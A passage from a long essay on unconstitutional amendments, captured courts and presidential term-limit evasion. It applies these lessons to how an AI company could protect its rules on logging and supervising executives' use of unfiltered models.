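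The dissenters pointed out that the amendment article contained no such limit. They also doubted that anyone could know in advance what belonged to the basic structure, and the judges in the majority did give different lists, which later courts have added to case by case. France's Constitutional Council, by contrast, does not accept that a court may declare an amendment unlawful, because it regards amendments as acts of popular sovereignty, according to Mendy (2026) in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment and Re-enactment*.

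Indira Gandhi's government responded to the judgment a day later by passing over the three most senior remaining judges, all of whom had voted with the majority, and making one of the dissenters chief justice. In 1975, after a lower court found Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from reviewing her election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment but upheld her election on other grounds.

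In 1976, during a state of emergency, Parliament tried to end the argument by passing the Forty-second Amendment. One clause declared that the power to amend had no limits, and another barred courts from questioning any amendment on any ground. In *Minerva Mills Ltd. v. Union of India* (1980), which arose from the nationalization of a textile company, all five judges of the Supreme Court of India held both clauses void. Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud, writing for four of them, wrote that a body with limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited, and that the power to amend does not include the power to destroy.

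In Hart's terms, the Indian argument denies Parliament self-embracing omnipotence, at least over the limits on its own power. A reviewer who accepted the argument would also strike down the vote that makes the example company's chief executive the sole amender, even if nobody had entrenched the amendment rule.

Justice P. N. Bhagwati, who wrote separately, noted that the ban on judicial review on "any ground" also covered procedural defects. If Parliament had passed an amendment by a simple majority instead of the required two-thirds, nobody could have challenged it, so the two-thirds rule would have been unenforceable. Similarly, if a company's committee abolishes the role of the person who checks whether changes are valid, it also weakens the four-vote rule, the ratification rule and every waiting period, because no one can then rule that the committee broke them.

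### Colombia, Kenya and Israel

Colombia's Constitutional Court may review amendments only for errors of procedure. In 2003 it reasoned that whether a body has the power to act is a procedural question, and that the power to reform the constitution does not include the power to replace it. To decide whether an amendment replaces the constitution, the court compares the constitution before and after the amendment and checks whether an opposite element has replaced an essential one.

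President Álvaro Uribe's attempts to stay in office tested this idea twice. In 2005 Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed presidents a second consecutive term, and Uribe won one. In February 2010 it voted seven to two to strike down a law calling a referendum on a third term. It found serious procedural violations, including overspending in the campaign to collect signatures. It also found that twelve years in office would let one president shape most of the bodies meant to check the presidency, because the constitution's drafters had set their members' terms with a shorter presidency in mind. Uribe, who was still very popular, accepted the decision and left office that August. Colombia is probably the best case for the doctrine, though it helped that several of Uribe's allies wanted to succeed him.

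Kenya's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2022 but rejected the basic structure doctrine. President Uhuru Kenyatta and the opposition leader Raila Odinga supported the Building Bridges Initiative, a large package of amendments that would have created the post of prime minister and 70 new constituencies. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both stopped it in 2021, partly because they thought it altered the constitution's basic structure. The Supreme Court saw no need to add a limit that the drafters had not written, since Kenya's constitution already requires a referendum for changes to its most important provisions.

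The package failed anyway because of who had started it. Its promoters had used the popular initiative, which lets citizens propose an amendment by collecting a million signatures. The court held that a president may not use this route, and found that Kenyatta was behind the proposal even though a committee had formally promoted it. The ruling partly addresses the worry that a chief executive banned from proposing changes could have a willing colleague propose them. A reviewer who is allowed to investigate who is behind a proposal can catch some of these cases, but only when there is evidence of the connection.

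Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as a partial constitution, are much easier to change. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* notes that the Knesset can pass one by a simple majority. In July 2023, the Knesset amended a Basic Law to take away judges' power to overturn government decisions they consider extremely unreasonable. The vote was 64 to none, with the opposition boycotting. On January 1, 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges agreed that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, so most of the disagreement was about whether this case was extreme enough.

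Critics had reason to complain that the judges were deciding a dispute about their own power. The result was also fragile. Two of the eight had already retired and could vote only because Israeli law gives retiring judges three months to finish their cases.

Kenya and Israel suggest that a reviewer is more useful where the amendment procedure is weak. Similarly, Mendy argues that a harder procedure for amending a constitution's basic features can serve as the safeguard that the basic structure doctrine has provided. The example company began in Israel's position, with three insiders able to change anything. If it adopts the four-vote rule and ratification by trustees, its reviewer can safely intervene less often.

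### Captured courts

The doctrine protects a constitution only as long as the judges want to protect it. Honduras's 1982 constitution had one of the strictest term limits in the world. It restricted presidents to a single term, made that limit unamendable, and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In December 2012, Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became the country's president in 2014, and in April 2015 the new judges ruled that the term limit violated rights such as freedom of expression and could not be applied. The electoral authorities declared him the winner of a second term in 2017.

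The Honduran judges inverted the doctrine. They used the language of higher principles to remove a clause that the original drafters had made unamendable, rather than to review an amendment.

Bolivia's Plurinational Constitutional Tribunal took a similar course. In February 2016, voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have allowed President Evo Morales to run again. In November 2017, the tribunal ruled that term limits violated the right to political participation in the American Convention on Human Rights. Morales's party controlled the legislature, which had chosen the candidates for the tribunal. Morales ran in 2019 and resigned amid protests over alleged fraud. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, disagreed with the tribunal in 2021, saying that indefinite re-election is not a human right.

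David Landau and Rosalind Dixon call such decisions abusive judicial review. Their 2020 article of that name defines it as judging that intentionally undermines the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, judges uphold a government's actions against its opponents or its changes to the rules. In the strong form, they dismantle a safeguard themselves, as in Honduras and Bolivia. A government may prefer a court ruling to an amendment because the court's good reputation makes the result look like law instead of politics. A ruling is also quicker, since the government needs only a majority of the judges, not two-thirds of parliament or a referendum.

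Turkey's Constitutional Court has disappointed defenders of the doctrine both by striking down amendments and by leaving them in place. In 2008 it relied on the unamendable principle of secularism to strike down amendments that would have let women wear headscarves at universities, although the constitution allowed it to review only the form of amendments. More recently it has left even highly controversial amendments alone. The legal scholar Ergun Özbudun, cited by Garlicki and Roznai, explains this by saying that the governing party had gained almost total control over the judiciary. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* adds that Turkish courts banned 27 parties between 1961 and 2019. Most were Kurdish parties said to threaten territorial integrity or religious parties said to threaten secularism, both of which are unamendable principles. It concludes that unamendable clauses are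 most open to misuse in the fragile democracies that are most likely to adopt them.

Even an independent court can lose the power to review amendments if politicians can amend its powers. In January 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment requiring security clearance for judges and judicial candidates. Slovakia's constitution has no unamendable clause, but the court found an "implicit substantive core" that included the independence of judges. According to Garlicki and Roznai, it was the first court in Europe to void an amendment for breaching an unwritten limit. In December 2020, parliament amended the constitution to bar the court from reviewing whether constitutional laws conform to it.

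Slovakia's parliament responded by barring the court from reviewing constitutional amendments, the same kind of ban that India's Supreme Court had declared void in 1980. One argument for the ban is that the Slovak court had claimed a power no one had given it, in a case about security checks on judges. But the ban covered all future amendments, including ones far more dangerous than a security check.

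Preuss concludes from the Czech experience that nobody should rely on a single institution, and that protected values are safe only if most politicians and most of the public share them. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to a company, where dismissing one person may be enough to gain control of the reviewer.

### Independence

If the example company wants its outside reviewer to strike down changes as well as inspect logs, it should first consider the effect of letting the chief executive choose the reviewer, set the reviewer's pay or end the contract. A reviewer who does whatever the chief executive wants would catch no abusive changes. If the three insiders vote as a bloc, an independent reviewer who catches four out of five abusive changes would cut the chance that one passes from 7.2 to 1.4 percent.

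The result is much worse if the reviewer can also strike down rules that were in the policy from the start, as the courts in Honduras and Bolivia did. A captured reviewer could then abolish logging whenever the chief executive wanted to, which in this model is 20 percent of the time. If the chance of capture is above about 31 percent, the company would be safer with no reviewer.

The company can avoid this risk by giving the reviewer a narrower power. The reviewer should be able to reject changes that weaken a protected rule, but should not be able to remove the rule or have any say over changes that strengthen it. A captured reviewer would then offer no protection but could do little new damage. The trustees should appoint the reviewer for a single fixed term, so that no one can offer reappointment as a reward. The company should also set the reviewer's budget for the whole term at the start.

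Judges may lose promotion for ruling against the government. In 1976, during India's emergency, Justice Khanna was the only one of five judges to hold that the government could not detain people without any recourse to the courts. The government passed him over for chief justice the following January, and he resigned.

### Telling an adjustment from an abolition

A reviewer who blocked every change to the logging rule would soon lose the company's confidence, and deservedly. The German court's distinction between modifying a principle and abandoning it is a good start, but the judges who applied it in 1970 split five to three. The distinction is easier to apply if the reviewer asks two smaller questions. After the change, could an outsider still find out who used an unfiltered model, when and for what? And is there anyone whose use the outsider could not trace?

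In *Minerva Mills*, which bears on the second question, the government argued that its amendment left fundamental rights in force against some laws. The majority replied that taking a right away completely in a limited area can abolish it, just as weakening it everywhere can. They accepted that Parliament might reasonably withdraw certain rights from a defined field, but were troubled that this amendment covered an open-ended range of laws. Bhagwati disagreed on this point and would have upheld that part of the amendment.

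The table applies these ideas to a reviewer who inspects the logs every 30 days.

| Proposed change | What the reviewer could still see | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for 12 months instead of 24 | Everything | Adjustment |
| Encrypt the logs so that the reviewer and a second person must open them together | Everything, if the second person cannot refuse | Adjustment |
| Delete logs after 24 hours | About one day in 30 | Abolition |
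| Stop logging the chief executive's sessions | Nothing about one person | Abolition |
| Stop logging projects on a list that the committee can extend | Everything at first, perhaps nothing later | Abolition |

The last proposal resembles the Ninth Schedule of India's constitution, a list of laws that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. Parliament created it in 1951 for 13 land reform laws and later expanded it to 284. In 2007, nine judges led by Sabharwal ruled that courts could review any law added after the *Kesavananda* judgment.

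A Czech case suggests that an amendment written for a single occasion is another warning sign. In 2009 the main Czech parties agreed to hold early elections to end a political crisis, and they passed a special constitutional act that shortened only that parliament's term. The Constitutional Court struck it down under a clause that forbids changing the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by law, partly because the act settled a single case instead of setting a general rule. The ruling looks excessive, since early elections were hardly a threat to democracy and Czech politicians had used the same method in 1998 without trouble. Preuss notes that the court has since moved away from it. But the objection to one-off rules is still worth applying in a company, where an amendment that names one person or one weekend probably grants a permission that someone could not get in the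 ordinary way.

Gradual change is harder to handle. Suppose the committee cuts the log retention period by a quarter at every policy review. No single cut looks like abolition, but after eight cuts the period has fallen from 24 months to 2.4. Garlicki and Roznai doubt that the unconstitutional amendment doctrine works well against such erosion, since courts usually examine amendments one at a time. The company's reviewer should compare each proposal with the rule as first adopted, not the latest version, and state the acceptable minimum in advance.

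### Complaints and remedies

Courts usually wait for someone with a grievance to bring a case. In *Minerva Mills*, the government argued that the challenge to the Forty-second Amendment was hypothetical. The majority answered that the amendment was already in operation and by itself permitted violations of rights, so the judges did not have to wait for a particular law. A company needs a rule that makes challenges even easier, because most of the people an unlogged model could harm are outsiders who will never hear of the change, and the employees who do hear of it may be afraid to object. Either outside member of the committee, any trustee, and any administrator who has to carry out the change should be able to bring a complaint. The reviewer should automatically receive the text of every amendment and be able to start a case without a complaint.

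A court that strikes down an amendment also needs an effective remedy. Chandrachud warned that rights without remedies are "writ in water". When the Czech court struck down the special act, it also canceled the president's decision to call the election, because otherwise the vote might have gone ahead. Similarly, if the reviewer voids an exemption from logging, the old rule should come back into force and every permission granted under the exemption should end the same day.

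Some losses would remain, because nobody can recreate a log that the software never recorded, so the existing rule should stay in force until the reviewer decides. If the company has a good reason to keep new records from its own staff in the meantime, it can seal them, and destroy them if the reviewer approves the change.

### Internal courts at AI labs

AI companies might not have to build such a reviewer from scratch. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026), published by the legal magazine Lawfare, proposes that AI labs set up internal courts. The proposal concerns AI constitutions, not access policies. AI constitutions cover questions such as when a model may report a customer's crimes, but they are often vague, and labs have no settled way to interpret them or refine them between releases.

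Users would start the process by pressing a button to flag a response they think breaks the rules. A model could also flag cases in which it is unsure. AI would sort the complaints and pass on those that raise a new and widely relevant question, and a court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would choose which to hear. The judges would investigate cases themselves instead of listening to opposing lawyers, and they could invite written arguments from the public. They would publish their reasons, and the lab would use these to train later models.

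Several of these ideas would suit access rules. Published reasons would make it harder to treat similar requests differently. Judges who investigate for themselves are useful when there is no injured party to argue the case. The public could not see the logs, but it could comment on general questions, such as how long a company should keep them. The flags would have to come from elsewhere, though, because customers may notice a strange answer but cannot see that an executive used a model alone. Access software could send a case to the court whenever someone overrides a restriction or switches off a log.

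The staffing is a more serious problem. Darmon and Reed would fill the court with employees by default, because judging model behavior takes technical knowledge and outsiders cannot make the changes to the model's weights that rulings lead to. Only the first reason applies to an access rule, since an administrator can revoke a permission on an outsider's order. The conflict of interest is also greater, because a chief executive may have no personal stake in how a model answers a question about groundwater reports but has an obvious one in whether executives may use an unfiltered model without a record. Judges who depend on the chief executive for their jobs would be in much the same position as the two subordinates on the access committee. Darmon and Reed do allow other arrangements, such as outside members or a design inspired by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees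 that elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

Darmon and Reed defend the internal design partly by pointing to the failure of Meta's Oversight Board, which decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. They blame the narrow reach of its decisions, its part-time members and its position outside the company, which left Meta free to reject its recommendations. The first two criticisms are persuasive, but the third seems mistaken. Meta could ignore the board's recommendations because it had never agreed to be bound by them, not because the board was outside the company, and a chief executive can ignore or disband an internal court at least as easily. Access disputes would also be far rarer than disputes over posts, so a part-time court might cope.

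The proposal barely addresses who may change the rules that the court interprets. It treats gradual reinterpretation as an advantage, which is sensible for a model that meets unforeseen situations. But reinterpreting access rules could become a way around the four-vote requirement. Three compliant judges out of five could stretch the meaning of "alone" as easily as three committee members could, without amending anything. The company could prevent this by requiring the court to resolve doubts about a protected rule in favor of more supervision, and by sending anyone who wants a looser reading back to the amendment procedure.

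A five-member court could then have two employees who know the company's systems and three people whom the trustees appoint for single fixed terms. The employees could explain the access software to the others but could not outvote them.

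## How well entrenched rules hold in practice

An amendment rule protects something only if people still follow it when it stands in their way. Political scientists have tested this on hundreds of constitutions. Some count how often countries amend under easy and hard procedures, and others study rulers who wanted to get rid of a particular rule. A company can learn more from the studies of rulers, because a chief executive who wants an exception is more like a president in a last term than a parliament making routine repairs. The counts still help in judging whether requiring a fourth vote or a second body makes much difference.

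### Whether hard procedures mean fewer amendments

In 1994 the political scientist Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the 50 American states and about 30 countries. He scored each amendment procedure by adding up points for its hurdles, then compared the scores with the number of amendments a year. Constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments, and so did shorter ones. But according to Garoupa and Botelho's *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* (2021), Bjørn Erik Rasch and Roger Congleton found the link between difficulty and amendment inconsistent. They also objected that a plain count gives minor corrections the same weight as major reforms.

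In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested whether features of the amendment procedure, such as the voting threshold and the number of bodies that had to agree, predicted how often 790 past and present constitutions were amended. They also tested what they called amendment culture, meaning a country's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. Because they couldn't survey past generations, they estimated it from the amendment rate of the country's previous constitution. That rate predicted the current one better than any feature of the procedure. None of the procedural features had a statistically significant effect, and constitutions with higher voting thresholds, if anything, were amended more often.

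The study's weak point is its stand-in for culture, the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution. Countries often keep their amendment rule when they write a new constitution, so the old rate may reflect the rule as well as attitudes. The study would then attribute some of the rule's effect to culture. Drafters may also choose high thresholds because they expect a lot of pressure for change, which would make the thresholds look useless. The sample also includes dictatorships, where a ruler who controls parliament can meet any threshold, as China's did in 2018.

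Researchers also disagree about what makes a constitution hard to amend. Some indexes measure only the required majority, some count the bodies that must agree, and others also include delays or elections. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the existing indexes, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5. One pair had a negative correlation, so constitutions rated rigid on one index tended to be rated flexible on the other. Garoupa and Botelho suspect that scholars have measured different things under the same name.

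George Tsebelis, who defends the older view in a 2025 book, measures rigidity by asking which changes the people with a vote could agree on. The chapter *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* illustrates this with seven legislators who each want a different version of a rule, numbered from 1 to 7. If a change needs five votes, a rule anywhere from 3 to 5 cannot be changed. With the rule at 3, for example, only four legislators want a higher number and only two want a lower one. If a change needs six votes, a rule anywhere from 2 to 6 cannot be changed. Tsebelis calls this range the core, and a wider core means a more rigid constitution.

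The same method shows how the four-vote rule affects the example company. Suppose supervision of unfiltered models is rated from 1 (least) to 5 (most), and the three insiders want 1 while the two outsiders want 4 and 5. If a change needs three votes, the insiders can lower any rule to 1. If it needs four, they cannot loosen a rule at 4, but a rule at 1 would also stay in place because only the two outsiders would vote to tighten it. The company should therefore get the rule right before it raises the threshold to four votes.

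On this theory, a rigid constitution will have few important amendments, but a flexible one may have many or few, depending on whether anyone wants them. Tsebelis tested the theory on 103 democracies, leaving out any undemocratic years, and asked experts on each country to grade its amendments by importance. More rigid constitutions had fewer or less important amendments, while flexible ones varied widely. An earlier article, *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, made the same case with 94 democracies. The main weakness is the grading, which for some countries relied on a single expert.

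Tsebelis has the stronger argument for present purposes, because an abusive exception is an important change, and a threshold can't do much where nobody is free to refuse. But written rules may have only a small effect in any one case. Richard Albert objects that unwritten habits can outweigh the written procedure, and Tsebelis replies that such habits are noise, which averages out over many countries. In a simulation of 100 invented countries with a great deal of noise, Tsebelis recovers the true effect of the written rules almost exactly, but the rules explain less than 6 percent of the variation between those countries. That is good enough for a researcher estimating the average effect of rigidity, but a company has only one policy, and its habits could easily matter more than the text.

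Habits can also make a constitution harder to change than it looks. Britain has no special amendment procedure, but its politicians hold back from changing constitutional rules. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) treats this restraint as a form of rigidity. In Greece, the drafters wanted to give the people a larger role, so they required an election between the two votes on an amendment. But voters choose parties for other reasons, and the real obstacle to amendment is distrust between the parties. Contiades and Fotiadou doubt that a single number can capture this kind of political culture.

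Garoupa and Botelho studied 37 countries, the members of the European Union and some of their neighbors, and found no clear sign that constitutions that are very hard to amend have fewer unamendable clauses, even though they have less need of them. The sample is small, and limits that courts have found without any basis in the text are hard to record. Still, a company that adopts the four-vote rule should not assume that the rule also settles what nobody may change.

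### Flexibility and lifespan

Hard amendment rules may shorten a constitution's life. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied constitutions adopted since 1789 and found that those that were easier to amend tended to last longer. A country that can't easily amend its constitution may have to live with a fault or start again. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Leviton, Albert gives the three researchers' average lifespan for a constitution as 19 years, or 43 years in democracies. Albert also describes an extreme case, the constitution that John Locke drafted for Carolina in 1669. Locke meant it to be unamendable, but the colony's owners revised it several times and the colonists never fully accepted it.

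Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin have severely criticized the book's statistics, according to Contiades and Fotiadou. Causation may also run the other way, because a stable country can keep an easy amendment procedure with little risk. Longevity is also a poor measure of success for an access policy, which could last 20 years because executives rewrote it whenever they liked. Still, the finding supports keeping the top tier short, because a team that can't get an outdated rule changed has a reason to ignore the policy or ask for a new one.

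### Presidents who wanted to stay

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 cases since 2000, across 106 countries, in which a president reached the end of their last permitted term. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, 40 of which succeeded. In 46 of the 60, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution. The table sorts the attempts by the main method used.

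| Route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and counting terms from zero | 5 | 5 |
| Having the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Presidents favored amendment because it put them on solid legal ground, but it also gave opponents a public proposal to vote on. Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 met resistance the president had not expected. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party refused to go along. A court stopped only one, Uribe's attempt at a third term in Colombia.

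In Malawi, a voting threshold and political resistance together protected the presidential term limit. In July 2002 President Bakili Muluzi needed two-thirds of parliament to abolish it. According to Versteeg and colleagues, his side bribed influential politicians and used the party's youth militia to intimidate opponents, but still fell three votes short. Eight members of his own party had campaigned against the proposal and voted against it. If a simple majority had been enough, their votes would not have mattered. Muluzi then asked for just one more term, but by then churches, foreign donors and prominent businessmen had joined the opposition, and the bill never left committee.

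Elsewhere people stopped presidents who did seem to have the votes. Supporters of Paraguay's president, Horacio Cartes, had majorities in both chambers in 2017 and changed the Senate's procedural rules to help pass an amendment. Protesters then set fire to part of the Congress building, one protester died, and Cartes gave up after the Catholic Church joined his opponents. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building and the army forced President Blaise Compaoré to resign. But resistance doesn't always work, and people get killed. In Cameroon, dozens died in riots in 2008, and President Paul Biya removed his term limit anyway.

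Strict amendment procedures did not stop leaders who had overwhelming support or could make it appear that they did. Rwanda required a three-quarters vote in both chambers and a referendum to change the presidential term. President Paul Kagame's supporters met these requirements in 2015, with 98.9 percent of the referendum vote. The amendment gave Kagame alone an extra seven-year term, after which he may serve two five-year terms and stay in office until 2034. A high threshold can also protect a bad rule. In Togo, a requirement that four-fifths of the legislature approve amendments held up an attempt to restore term limits.

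This evidence doesn't show how many attempts high thresholds prevent. As Versteeg and colleagues point out, presidents seldom call a vote they expect to lose, so most of the failed attempts came from presidents who misjudged their chances. Some of those who left on time may have wanted to stay but thought they had no chance. The study therefore probably understates the effect of high thresholds.

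Whether leaders obey a rule also depends on how much they lose by obeying it. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that forces them out only temporarily, because they can hope to return. A company could apply this by giving executives a slow, supervised way to get the access they want. A chief executive gains little by breaking the rule if they can use an unfiltered model a week later with a second person in the room.

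### What courts did with entrenchment clauses

Courts more often helped presidents evade term limits than stopped them. According to *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, courts played some part in 30 percent of the successful evasions. Only the constitutional courts of Colombia and Niger tried to halt an evasion, and Niger's failed.

Judges in Europe have generally been more independent. *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, by the political scientist Michael Hein, analyzes 114 decisions made by supreme and constitutional courts there between 1945 and 2016. ("Militant democracy" is the idea that a democracy may restrict those who would use its own procedures to abolish it.) In 28 of the cases, the court used an entrenchment clause to strike down an amendment, mostly in central and eastern Europe after 1990. Hein judges that only about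 a third of these rulings protected something essential, such as human rights or the rule of law, and that the rest stopped elected parliaments from making changes they were entitled to make.

Which rulings belong in which group is partly a matter of opinion. Hein's method also can't detect abusive amendments that nobody proposed because a clause forbade them, so the clauses may have done more good than the cases suggest. But the proportion is bad enough to worry anyone drafting such a clause. Hein's companion paper, *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, covers 153 decisions and found that courts usually left amendments alone. Their conduct depended mainly on how democratic the country was, how politicized the appointment of judges was, and how fragmented the party system was. A company can control how politicized the appointment of its reviewer is, which is a further reason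 to let the trustees choose the example company's reviewer. The reviewer should also publish every refusal, so that the trustees can tell whether the rulings protect supervision or just obstruct useful changes.

### Why rulers obey

None of the 60 presidents simply ignored the limit, which is odd if courts rarely stop presidents. The usual explanation is that some rules are self-enforcing, meaning that those in power obey them because they would be worse off if they didn't. The best-known model of this is in the political scientist Barry Weingast's "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (1997).

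Weingast imagines a ruler who can stay in power with the support of either of two groups of citizens. If both resist an abuse, the ruler backs down or loses power. If only one resists, the abuse continues and that group is worse off for having tried. Each group therefore wants to resist only if it expects the other to do the same.

The example company has a similar structure. Suppose the chief executive orders an unlogged session without changing the policy. The chief executive can fire the administrators if only they refuse, and can assure the directors that everything is in order if only they object. Saving the rule is worth 4 to each group, and resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1. In each cell of the table, the administrators' payoff comes first.

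| | Directors resist | Directors go along |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators resist | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Administrators go along | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Administrators and directors are both better off if they resist together. But if each group expects the other to go along, neither has a reason to resist, and the breach succeeds although everyone but the chief executive dislikes it. Suppose successful resistance is worth 4 to the administrators, and resisting carries a penalty of 1 whether or not it succeeds. If they think the directors will resist with probability *p*, they can expect 4*p* − 1 from resisting, which is more than zero if *p* is above one in four. If the penalty is 3, perhaps because resisting means losing a job, *p* has to be above three in four. Protecting people who refuse an improper order therefore makes the same rule much easier to defend.

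A clear rule helps by raising *p*. People often disagree about whether a leader has gone too far, and each may doubt that others see it the same way. But nearly everyone can tell when a president limited to two terms starts a third. Political scientists call such a point of agreement a focal point, and Versteeg and colleagues think attempts to change term limits gave scattered opponents one. The rule "No one uses an unfiltered model alone" works the same way. If the rule were instead "Staff use unfiltered models with appropriate care," an administrator who objected couldn't be sure that a single director would agree.

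The problem is harder in Weingast's full model because the ruler can buy off one group. If the chief executive offers the directors something worth 4 to go along, they do better by taking it than by resisting for 3. Weingast answers that the groups will deal with each other again, so a group that sells out the other may need its help later. This is less reassuring in a company, where a director may leave next year with valuable shares.

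In "Parchment and Politics" (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why powerful people obey a constitution. Court enforcement isn't a sufficient answer, because it doesn't explain why they obey the courts. Part of his answer is coordination. People who disagree about the best rule may still prefer a settled one to a fight over the rules every year. Another part is investment. Parties, officials and businesses plan around an institution, and the longer it lasts, the more of them would lose if it were removed. Those who lose power may also want the protection they found inconvenient when they held it, so each side has a reason to respect that protection.

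A company can try to create this kind of support. If customers rely on a log for their own audits, or a team has the job of checking it, more people will notice and mind when someone switches it off. But people take time to come to rely on a policy, and they won't rely on it much if the company rewrites it every few weeks. Chief executives who control their own successions also don't expect to be in the minority one day, so they have less reason than a party leader to respect limits on the majority.

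### Who could resist a breach, and whether they would know

Several groups could penalize a chief executive who breaks an access policy. They differ in how much they can do and, even more, in what they can see.

| Group | What it could do | Would it know? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators who set permissions | Refuse the order or report it | Usually, if the order passes through them |
| Other employees | Protest, or leave together | Only through a leak or an announcement |
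| Outside directors and trustees | Question the chief executive or seek a dismissal | Only if someone below the chief executive can reach them |
| Customers | Take their business elsewhere | Almost never |
| Regulators | Investigate and impose penalties | Only if the company must report or an employee tells them |

The people with the most power to enforce an access rule mostly know the least about whether it is being followed. A president can't serve a third term in secret, but an executive's weekend session with a frontier model leaves no trace outside the company. Even a lapse involving thousands of people can go unnoticed, as the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms did.

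Suppose the chief executive gains 1 if a breach succeeds and loses the job, valued at 9, if others discover the breach and resist together. The breach is then worthwhile for the chief executive whenever the chance of discovery and joint resistance is below 10 percent. If people who know of a breach resist half the time, the chance of discovery has to be above 20 percent to deter it. With a log and an independent reader, the chance of discovery might be 90 percent and the chance of losing the job 45 percent. Without them, those chances might be only 10 percent and 5 percent, so the logging rule is needed to deter breaches of all the other rules.

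In Weingast's model, people who know of a breach must also expect others to act, and they can't expect that of someone who may not have heard about it. If the reviewer tells one director in confidence, that director can't expect the others to act. The reviewer should therefore send any finding of a breach to all the directors and trustees at once and list the recipients on it. Security may require leaving out details of the session, but not the fact that it broke a rule.

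Employees of AI companies can act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. But they were defending a chief executive against the board, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the outcome. A company can't assume that its staff will defend the access policy. Customers have even less reason to defend it, since a breach that harms strangers may not affect them and switching to a competitor is expensive.

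Regulators don't depend on the chief executive for pay or promotion, so they are the hardest group to buy off. But they can only enforce duties that the law imposes, and a breach of a company's own policy may not break any law. They would be more useful if the company had a duty to report breaches of its protected rules to them within a fixed period, and if that duty were clear enough that both the company and the regulator would recognize a reportable breach.

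### Changing a rule without amending it

A ruler who expects resistance to an amendment can try another route. In the study by Versteeg and colleagues, amendments worked 25 times out of 40, while new constitutions, court rulings and delayed elections together worked 13 times out of 14. The numbers are small, and presidents chose these other routes when they thought they would work. Still, the difference suggests that an open vote on an amendment is one of the better places to stop an abuse.

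Hard amendment rules may push change into these other routes. Lutz inferred that a constitution that lasts a long time with few amendments must be changing in some other way. The United States is the usual example, and *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many scholars believe new constitutional rules have become entrenched there without formal amendment. Contiades and Fotiadou caution that nobody has established how closely amendment difficulty and informal change are connected. A company that raises its amendment thresholds should at least expect more pressure on how its rules are interpreted and enforced.

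Reinterpretation can change a rule's meaning without amending its text. The Honduran and Bolivian courts abolished term limits, but a narrower reading can be enough to keep a president in office. Burundi's constitution allowed two terms, and in 2015 its Constitutional Court let President Pierre Nkurunziza run for a third by ruling that his first did not count, because parliament, not the voters, had chosen him. Even a numerical limit therefore requires someone to decide what counts towards it. The example company should send every interpretation of a protected rule to the trustees, so that they can spot any that loosen the rule and should have gone through the amendment procedure.

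A rule can also stay in the text while nobody enforces it. The Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden American states to deny anyone the vote because of race since 1870, but from about 1890 until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, southern states kept most Black citizens from voting through literacy tests, poll taxes and violence. In a company, non-enforcement would probably begin less deliberately. The reviewer could fall behind, an inspection could slip by a month, and after a year nobody would remember when the last one took place. Because nobody decided to stop the inspections, there would be no focal point for objections. The company can create one by setting a deadline with a consequence for missing it. For example, all permission to use unfiltered models could lapse if the reviewer has not signed off on an inspection within 60 days.

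Those who claim an emergency suspend a rule and promise to restore it later. Joseph Kabila's last term as president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo ended in December 2016, but the government said it could not organize an election in time. The country's Constitutional Court allowed him to stay until a successor took office, and voters did not get their election until December 2018. The government benefited from the delay it was responsible for ending. A company may have a real reason to postpone an inspection, such as a security incident that occupies everyone who understands the logs. If the access due for inspection is also suspended until the inspection takes place, nobody has an interest in prolonging the emergency.

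Replacing a constitution outright can restart the limits that applied under the old one. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, ran for a third term in 2000, arguing that his first did not count because it had begun before the constitution of 1993. Compaoré made the same kind of argument in Burkina Faso, where a two-term limit introduced in 2000 did not stop him from running in 2005 and 2010. The example company's fourth rule should make replacement as hard as amendment, but that does not fully solve the problem. Four members might approve a new policy in good faith, with every protection copied into it, and overlook that all the limits have restarted. A temporary permission that was about to expire would get another full period, and a reviewer limited to a single term could serve a second. The new policy should therefore state that time served, permissions used and bans in force under the old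 one continue to count.

Installing a loyal successor is the only way around presidential term limits that failed more often than it worked. Vladimir Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev, but four of the six presidents who tried it failed. A likely reason is that the successor gets the real powers of the office and may decide to use them. An employee who runs an AI session for a chief executive gets no such power and still needs the chief executive's goodwill, so a company can't expect the same disloyalty to protect it.

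## Entrenchment in company charters, trusts and special shares

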